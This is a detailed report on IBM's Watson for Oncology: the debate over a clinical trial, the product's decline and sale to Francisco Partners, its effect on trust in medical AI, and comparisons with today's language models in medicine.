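Andrew Norden, who had just left IBM, rejected the idea that the company should have run a trial first. He told STAT that many accepted medical practices have never been tested in a randomized trial, and that nobody has run one on parachutes for paratroopers. He thought the value of "bringing the best information to bear" on medical decisions was as obvious as the value of a parachute.

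Pilar Ossorio, a law professor who later wrote about the Cures Act, disagreed. She said IBM should have had to prove safety and efficacy first, "as an ethical matter, and as a scientific matter".

Norden was right that doctors often have to act without a trial, as the bladder cancer training session showed. But nobody needs a trial of parachutes because nearly everyone who jumps without one dies and nearly everyone who jumps with one lives. A cancer patient whose doctor doesn't consult Watson still gets a treatment, usually one that Watson would have accepted, so any benefit is likely to be small and nobody could see it without counting. Statisticians use a standard formula to estimate how many patients a trial needs in each group:

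n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the success rate without the product and p₂ the rate with it. The 7.84 gives the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm. The formula divides by the square of the small difference between the rates, so halving that difference roughly quadruples the number of patients.

The table's first two rows are based on the Thai study's figures for acceptable treatments, with 91 percent as the most that doctors using Watson could have reached. The survival rates in the last row are invented.

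| What the trial measures | Without Watson | With Watson | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatments a panel accepts, best case | 85% | 91% | About 460 |
| Treatments a panel accepts, half that gain | 85% | 88% | About 2,000 |
| Patients alive after five years | 50% | 52% | About 9,800 |

A trial of survival would have needed almost 20,000 patients and at least five years, and by then the treatments would have changed. IBM could reasonably have refused to run one. But a trial of doctors' treatment choices was feasible. The hospitals in Bangalore and Incheon had run nearly 1,300 patients' cases through Watson just to measure concordance, which is more than the basic sample size for such a trial. The trial would need somewhat more patients than that basic figure, because patients of the same doctor tend to get similar treatment, but IBM had access to dozens of hospitals.

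Norden's comparison is strongest for UB Songdo Hospital in Mongolia, where the alternative to Watson was a generalist's judgment. But if Watson's benefit there was large, a trial could have detected it with far fewer patients and at much lower cost.

The premise that Watson supplied the best information was also in doubt, and Norden had reason to know it. He made the comparison in an article published about two months after IBM managers received his slides describing "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. But he also told STAT that no computing system was ready for use in cancer care without expert human oversight.

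### Who could have noticed earlier?

Reporters had most of the facts they needed. Memorial Sloan Kettering said openly that its doctors were teaching Watson, and a 2013 conference abstract had described the invented patients. But early coverage was overwhelmingly positive and rarely asked whether the product could improve patients' outcomes, according to Science-Based Medicine's *IBM Watson versus cancer*. Darrow, writing for Fortune in June 2017, admitted falling into the same trap of extolling AI. STAT's reporters, by contrast, visited hospitals and watched people use the product, which any news organization could have done once the first hospitals had bought it.

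Hospital buyers were better placed to judge the software, because they could run their own old cases through it. The Danish hospital did this and turned the product down, but it didn't publish the result, so other hospitals couldn't learn from it. Other buyers had different priorities. Uhn Lee, who ran the program at Gil Medical Center, thought AI was inevitable in medicine and asked, "why don't we just start early?" A hospital that had advertised its new Watson center would also have been embarrassed to announce that Watson's advice was poor.

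Medical journals can only review what researchers submit, and by September 2017 nobody had published full results on Watson for Oncology in one. William Hersh had been calling for clinical studies since 2013, but on his personal blog. Conferences accepted abstracts reporting concordance, or how often Watson's recommendations matched those of doctors, which a hurried reader could mistake for evidence of quality.

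Investors could not see how much money Watson made because IBM did not publish its results separately. Virginia Rometty said this was to protect a young business. *IBM Watson Health scores another deal with FDA* (Lawrence, 2017) reported that at a large health-care investment conference in January 2017, Watson Health announced a data-sharing project with the FDA, the agency that might have regulated it, but gave no revenue figures. That May, the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya called Watson "a joke" on television. The investment bank Jefferies warned that consulting costs were putting customers off. These were good reasons to doubt IBM's share price, but they did not show whether Watson's advice was sound.

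The oncologists using Watson for Oncology and the IBM staff who heard their complaints knew the most about it. They had the least reason to speak publicly, and nobody was collecting their reports.

### IBM's managers and the case for the defense

Business schools now teach the episode as a problem of strategy. Vuori (2023), in a case for the business school INSEAD, describes senior managers and the media claiming that Watson would soon diagnose patients better than the sharpest doctors. Managers who believed that would have seen a trial as a delay rather than a way to learn something. That belief would fit David Ferrucci's account of warning the business side, which did not want to hear about the technology's limits. Some managers may also have understood the limits and expected the product to improve before those limits mattered. The slides show that managers had heard about the problems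 by 2017, but not what they believed when sales began.

In *The Shaming of Watson* (2018), Joel Selanikio, a physician and technology entrepreneur, argued that the critics had gone too far. He pointed out that the auditors at MD Anderson had made no finding against the technology. He thought it silly to complain that the public did not understand a cancer database, or that Watson was still learning about cancer, since doctors are still learning too. When STAT called it underwhelming that Watson had chosen the same chemotherapy as specialists in Florida, he replied that matching a doctor with more than a decade of training was astonishing for a computer.

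Specialists had told Watson which treatments to prefer, so its agreement with other specialists showed mainly that oncologists in New York and Florida treat lung cancer similarly. Selanikio saw no evidence of widespread objection among the doctors who used Watson, which was fair only as far as the published record went.

Selanikio, who defended Watson, conceded that IBM had hyped it relentlessly and that it needed more clinical validation and peer-reviewed research. He and Watson's critics largely agreed that IBM should have tested it better, but they disagreed about whether it was acceptable to sell it in the meantime.

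## How did Watson Health end, and what did it do to expectations?

Watson Health started losing customers in 2017 and cut staff in 2018. In 2022, IBM sold Watson Health's data and software businesses to a private equity firm. By then, few people in health care expected much of Watson. There is far less evidence for the common claim that the episode also damaged trust in medical AI in general.

### The cutbacks of 2018

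The decline began in the companies IBM had bought, most of whose products did not use Watson. Doug Meil, who later wrote a memoir of Explorys, one of those companies, described in Communications of the ACM how IBM planned to rebuild all their products on a new "Watson Health Cloud". That would have taken many years, and meanwhile IBM's product managers gave little priority to improving the software customers were already paying for. IBM also pressed the companies to replace their technology with its own. Explorys went to considerable trouble to switch to IBM's version of Hadoop, a system for storing and processing very large amounts of data, and IBM discontinued it right afterward.

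Explorys's customers began ending their contracts in 2017, and many more left in 2018. Meil thinks the business was past saving by about the start of 2017, months before STAT published its investigation of the cancer adviser. He tells the story from Explorys's side, but two engineers laid off from Phytel, another company IBM had bought, gave IEEE Spectrum a similar account. One complained that managers "couldn't decide on a road map", according to *Laid-off IBM Watson Health workers call AI initiative a bust* in Becker's Hospital Review. The engineers also said that managers proposed technically impossible projects.

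IBM laid off Watson Health staff at the end of May 2018, and accounts differ on how many. IBM gave no number but told reporters the layoffs affected "a small percentage" of the division's staff, according to Healthcare IT News' *IBM Watson slashed workforce this week*. Phytel engineers estimated that at least 300 people had received notice at Phytel, Explorys and Truven, including about 80 percent of Phytel's workforce. Inside sources in Healthcare Innovation's *IBM’s Watson Health wing left looking poorly after ‘massive’ layoffs* (2018) put the cuts at 50 to 70 percent of the whole division.

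Watson Health had about 7,000 employees the year before, so 300 people would be about 4 percent of its staff and half would be 3,500 people. IBM's description fits the engineers' estimate. The much higher figure may describe offices of the acquired companies, where an employee could easily have seen most desks become empty.

The cancer products survived. In March 2018, IBM told investors it was hiring aggressively in oncology, and on July 19 the US Department of Veterans Affairs announced that it had extended its partnership with Watson Health to support veterans with cancer (VA, 2018).

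Customers who stayed seem to have been fairly satisfied. Becker's Hospital Review's *Healthcare providers are increasing AI adoption* gives the 2019 ratings from KLAS, a firm that interviews buyers of health-care technology. IBM scored 86.2 out of 100, third among six AI vendors. KLAS interviewed only seven IBM customers, who used the product for medical research, genomics and educating cancer patients. A couple of them doubted it was worth the price in the long run. The rating probably also left out the least satisfied hospitals, because those that had cancelled were no longer customers.

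### Hospitals that dropped the cancer adviser

South Korea is the best-documented case of hospitals losing interest in Watson for Oncology. Gil Medical Center started using it in December 2016, and others soon followed. Six hospitals outside Seoul then formed an "AI Healthcare Consortium", which Korea Biomedical Review described as an attempt to compete with the large hospitals in and around the capital. Korean cancer patients could travel to a famous Seoul hospital, so regional hospitals had to give them a reason to stay.

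Some people saw publicity as the main reason for buying Watson. At a 2017 conference, Shin Soo-yong, a professor at Kyung Hee University, said that hospitals seemed to have adopted it "mainly for publicity reasons" and questioned whether anyone could trust it absolutely, according to Korea Biomedical Review. A doctor in Florida had told IBM much the same about his own hospital. But Kim Young-bo, who promoted Watson at Gil, also had a medical aim. South Korea treats stomach cancer unusually well, and Kim hoped the country could use Watson to share its methods with the world, Korea Biomedical Review reported.

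Song (2019) wrote in *Konyang University Hospital adds Watson for genomic data analysis* that by June 2019 Watson for Oncology was "quickly losing popularity" in Korean hospitals. Song named no hospital that had cancelled and gave no figures, so this is a reporter's judgment, though from a publication that had followed the product closely. The hospitals had held news conferences to announce that they were adopting Watson, but had no similar reason to announce that they were dropping it.

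Contrary to Song's expectation, Konyang University Hospital in Daejeon, which had used Watson for Oncology since April 2017, bought Watson for Genomics as well two years later. It cited the North Carolina study to explain the decision, including the claim that Watson had agreed with doctors 99 percent of the time, a figure that does not appear in the published paper.

Advertising for Watson for Oncology continued after enthusiasm for it had faded. In 2025 the medical tourism site Bookimed, in *Discover the Best Watson for Oncology Clinics in Republic of Korea*, still offered patients a place at Gil and claimed, without giving a source, that Watson for Oncology was "96% accurate". IBM had once reported that Watson matched a tumor board in 96% of lung cancer cases in India, but agreement with a tumor board isn't accuracy. The listing doesn't show that Gil was still using the product.

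### The sale to Francisco Partners

In February 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that IBM was thinking of selling Watson Health. The division had annual revenue of about $1 billion but was losing money, according to SiliconANGLE's *IBM sells assets from Watson Health business to Francisco Partners* (2022). Nearly all of that revenue must have come from the companies IBM had acquired, because even on generous assumptions the cancer and genomics products had brought in less than a tenth as much in all their years on the market up to 2018.

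IBM signed the sale on 21 January 2022. Neither company gave a price, but Ridley, in *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm*, reported that it was more than $1 billion. IBM had said in 2016 that it would have spent more than $4 billion acquiring and building the business, so it seems to have recovered roughly a quarter of that, plus whatever the businesses earned in between.

The product list in IBM and Francisco Partners' *Francisco Partners to Acquire IBM’s Healthcare Data and Analytics Assets* (2022) omits Watson for Oncology and consists mostly of products from companies IBM had bought. MarketScan, a collection of insurance claims data, and Micromedex, a drug reference for clinicians, came from Truven. The imaging software came from Merge. Social Program Management, which government agencies use to run benefits, came from Cúram, which IBM bought in 2011, four years before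 Watson Health existed.

Ridley reported that the core Watson technology stayed with IBM. What happened to the cancer adviser is less clear. A July 2026 paper, *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, treats it as part of the sale, but the joint announcement does not confirm this. IBM does not appear to have announced when it stopped selling or supporting the product, although it had introduced it with the help of a famous hospital and advertised it on national television.

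The sale closed on 30 June 2022. Francisco Partners (2022) named the new company Merative and put its headquarters in Ann Arbor, Michigan, where Truven had been based. In 2026 the firm still listed Merative as a current investment. Hospitals can still look up drugs in Micromedex, a former Watson Health product that predates Watson.

IBM kept the Watson name, and in May 2023 it announced watsonx, a general platform on which businesses can build, adapt and run AI models, including language models. A hospital could use it to build its own software, but it does not include the old cancer adviser. IBM is again selling tools for customers to build with, as it mostly did before 2011.

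### Did Watson damage trust in medical AI?

Press coverage of Watson turned from praise to ridicule. In the summer of 2017, Chief Healthcare Executive's *Disappointment with Watson a Matter of Expectations?* described a month of derision on social media. It accompanied a survey in which many people in health care knew Watson's name but not what it could do. After STAT's investigation that September, few reporters wrote about the product without mentioning its problems. In January 2026, CTech's *From Watson to ChatGPT Health* called Watson Health the most visible failure of the previous decade, as though nobody would dispute it.

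Ridicule of Watson did not necessarily spread to medical AI in general. Dark Daily reported that Isaac Kohane, who chaired biomedical informatics at Harvard Medical School, told Bloomberg during the bad publicity that IBM might have oversold Watson but that AI would one day "revolutionize medicine". The engineers who lost their jobs at Phytel also still expected AI to transform health care, though without IBM in the lead. Nobody seems to have counted favorable and unfavorable articles on medical AI before and after 2017, so the evidence is limited to examples like these.

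Repetition has also garbled both the praise and the criticism of Watson. An August 2025 review, *Transforming Cancer Nanotechnology Data Analysis and User Experience. Part II*, describes Watson for Oncology in the present tense as a "constantly updated" system that doctors use worldwide, and discusses it among language models. Fierce Healthcare's *Beyond the hype* refers to Watson's failure to detect cancer in a trial at MD Anderson. No such trial took place, and the MD Anderson tool was for choosing treatments, not detecting cancer.

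Doctors who have written about Watson often say it hurt trust, but they usually argue from general principles. Frownfelter (2021), a physician, wrote that IBM had asked care teams to trust its technology without working to earn that trust, and called the product's demise inevitable. He worked for another medical AI company, which stood to gain if readers decided the problem was IBM. He thought clinicians would come to trust AI once they saw it reduce problems such as unplanned admissions.

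There is good evidence that doctors can lose trust in a tool quickly. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a June 2026 review of 57 studies, found some in which trust collapsed after clinicians saw an AI system make mistakes, even though it was performing as well as expected. Something like this may have happened at hospitals where Watson recommended a treatment that the doctors considered out of date. But most doctors never used Watson and only read about it. Reading that a product has failed in New York or Copenhagen probably reduces trust much less than watching it fail with one's own patient.

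Cancer care workers who distrust AI today also have reasons that don't depend on Watson. In an April 2026 interview study, *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, these included the newness of the technology, the difficulty of explaining its output and the fear of losing their professional independence. Skepticism tended to fade as people used the tools and saw them perform well.

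Surveys and spending should be the best evidence, and they show no obvious damage to expectations. In a survey of American oncologists conducted between November 2022 and July 2023, more than four years after the worst of the publicity, 89.2 percent said AI could help with treatment, the job Watson for Oncology had done badly, and 95.6 percent said it could help with diagnosis, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Survey Reveals Oncologists’ Views*. The market research firm Global Market Insights put spending on AI in health care at $760 million in 2016 and more than $4 billion in 2020, which is growth of about 50 percent a year while Watson's reputation collapsed.

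This evidence does not prove that Watson did no harm. Spending might have grown faster without it, and such market estimates are rough. The oncologists were asked what AI could do, and someone who regretted buying Watson might still say yes. ChatGPT also came out just as the survey was starting, and excitement about it may have influenced some answers. A convincing study would have asked the same doctors the same questions in 2016 and 2019, or compared later purchases by hospitals that had used Watson with those by similar hospitals that had not. Without such a study, there is only anecdotal evidence that Watson set medical AI back, but there is much stronger evidence that it hurt IBM's standing in health care.

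### Watson as a warning about language models

Researchers still use Watson as a cautionary tale, though they disagree about what went wrong. *AI health literacy* suggests that hospital buyers and oncologists may not have known enough to tell IBM's marketing from clinical evidence. The paper calls this a "market literacy gap" but acknowledges that nobody has studied whether it affected any particular hospital's decision. *From Integrated Care to Learning Systems*, published in June 2026, calls Watson a teaching example of software that hospitals installed with no way for it to learn from its results. In October 2026, *Artificial intelligence and anti-cancer drugs* still called it a "recent example" of hype running ahead of science.

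These arguments don't depend on how Watson worked. A company can sell hospitals any system that does well on tests before anyone has measured its effect on patients, and the hospitals may then find it hard to judge. *From Integrated Care to Learning Systems* discusses Watson alongside a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers tested that program at a large American hospital, it did much worse than its developer had claimed and raised many false alarms. Hospitals don't seem to have become much more careful since. According to *The Deployment Gap*, about half of those that use AI don't track whether it works.

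The best support for the warning comes from an experiment by Bean and colleagues in *Nature Medicine*, which *The Deployment Gap* summarizes. They gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom descriptions of medical problems and asked them to identify the condition, some with the help of one of three language models. The models working alone named the right condition 94.9 percent of the time. People using the models did so less than 34.5 percent of the time, no better than a control group that used ordinary sources such as search engines.

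The 60-point gap arose in the exchange between the model and the person. Someone describing a headache may not think to mention a stiff neck, and may not recognize the right answer among several suggestions. IBM faced a similar problem, since Watson for Oncology depended on what a nurse typed in and on whether the doctor could spot bad advice. But the participants were members of the public, and an oncologist would be far better at identifying the relevant details and judging the suggestions.

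Doctors also gain less from a good model than one might expect. Asia Business Daily's *AI may excel in task-level skills* (2025) reports a study in which doctors diagnosed cases with 74 percent accuracy on their own and 76 percent with ChatGPT, while ChatGPT alone reached 90 percent. The article uses Watson to warn against confusing a task with a job. Diagnosing a disease from a written case is one task, but a doctor's job also includes finding out what should go into that case.

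### The argument that the comparison fails

People who reject the comparison point out that language models can do what Watson couldn't. CTech argues that companies were just as ambitious in Watson's day but had weaker technology. Watson struggled with doctors' notes, which are full of jargon and scattered across many records, while current models can read such notes in seconds and usually understand them. If messy records were the main reason the MD Anderson project failed, that obstacle is largely gone, though models tested in 2025 still had trouble reconstructing the order of a patient's treatments.

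In KevinMD's *Gradually, then suddenly* (2026), Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, describes a doctor looking up the dose of apixaban, a blood thinner, for a clot in the lung. Doctors have long been able to do this, but the older reference works can't account for the fact that this patient is 82, weighs 243 pounds, has weak kidneys and had bleeding in the gut three years ago. A language model can, and Wachter says its answer resembles what a colleague might give. IBM's researchers called this kind of question scenario-based, and their best system answered such questions correctly less than half the time.

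Wachter was not impressed when language models first passed medical exams, which he saw as no greater a feat than Watson's win on *Jeopardy!* He changed his mind when they did well on very complex published cases, and then on communication and apparent empathy. So he treats Watson as the standard a new system has to beat, and he thinks current ones have beaten it.

A trial of AMIE, a Google language model for diagnostic conversations, is strong evidence on this side. According to *The Deployment Gap*, specialists who did not know which was which rated AMIE above primary care physicians on 30 of 32 measures. AMIE also did better on 25 of 26 measures of the patients' experience. But the patients were actors, and everyone communicated by typing, which suits a language model better than it suits a doctor. IBM never published a comparison like this for any of its medical products.

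The trial also mainly tested diagnosis. The Conversation's August 2026 article *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* reports that doctors are still better than AI at weighing treatment options. IBM sold Watson for Oncology specifically to weigh treatment options, so the comparison holds up best for that task. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed*, published in early 2026, reviewed the previous year's most influential studies. It similarly found impressive results in narrow evaluations and raised the question of where performance breaks down in real care.

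Doctors have also adopted the new tools on their own initiative. Wachter says that two years earlier all of his residents would have named the reference work UpToDate as their main source, and now they would all name OpenEvidence, which uses a language model to search the medical literature. Few hospitals have bought it, but it is free, and doctors started using it on their phones. Hospital managers brought in Watson for Oncology, some of them for the publicity, and several doctors then found little use for it. OpenEvidence's popularity is a good sign that it saves time, but doesn't prove that its answers are right.

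Better technology does not settle whose judgment a recommendation reflects. Wachter imagines an Alzheimer's drug that costs $50,000, slows the disease by three months and carries a 1 percent risk of a bleed in the brain. Whether software recommends it depends on a judgment about what those three months are worth. Watson for Oncology reflected such judgments by a few doctors at one hospital. A language model reflects them too, and their source is often harder to trace. One remedy is to base recommendations on written guidelines. *Prospective multi-centre evaluation of guideline−based artificial intelligence to streamline multidisciplinary tumour board*, a study published in August 2026, argues that such a system can show doctors the rules and evidence behind each recommendation, provided someone keeps the rules up to date and allows for which treatments are available locally.

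Wachter also thinks that the order in which hospitals adopt AI matters. He compares medicine to driverless cars, which began with cruise control and then covered millions of miles with a person watching. Hospitals have started with software that writes up a doctor's conversation with a patient, where a mistake is usually easy to correct. IBM went almost straight to cancer treatment. Wachter's main fear is that an AI system will kill a patient in a well-publicized case before doctors and the public trust the technology, setting medical AI back five years. Watson is a poor test of this prediction, since nobody has shown that it harmed a patient.
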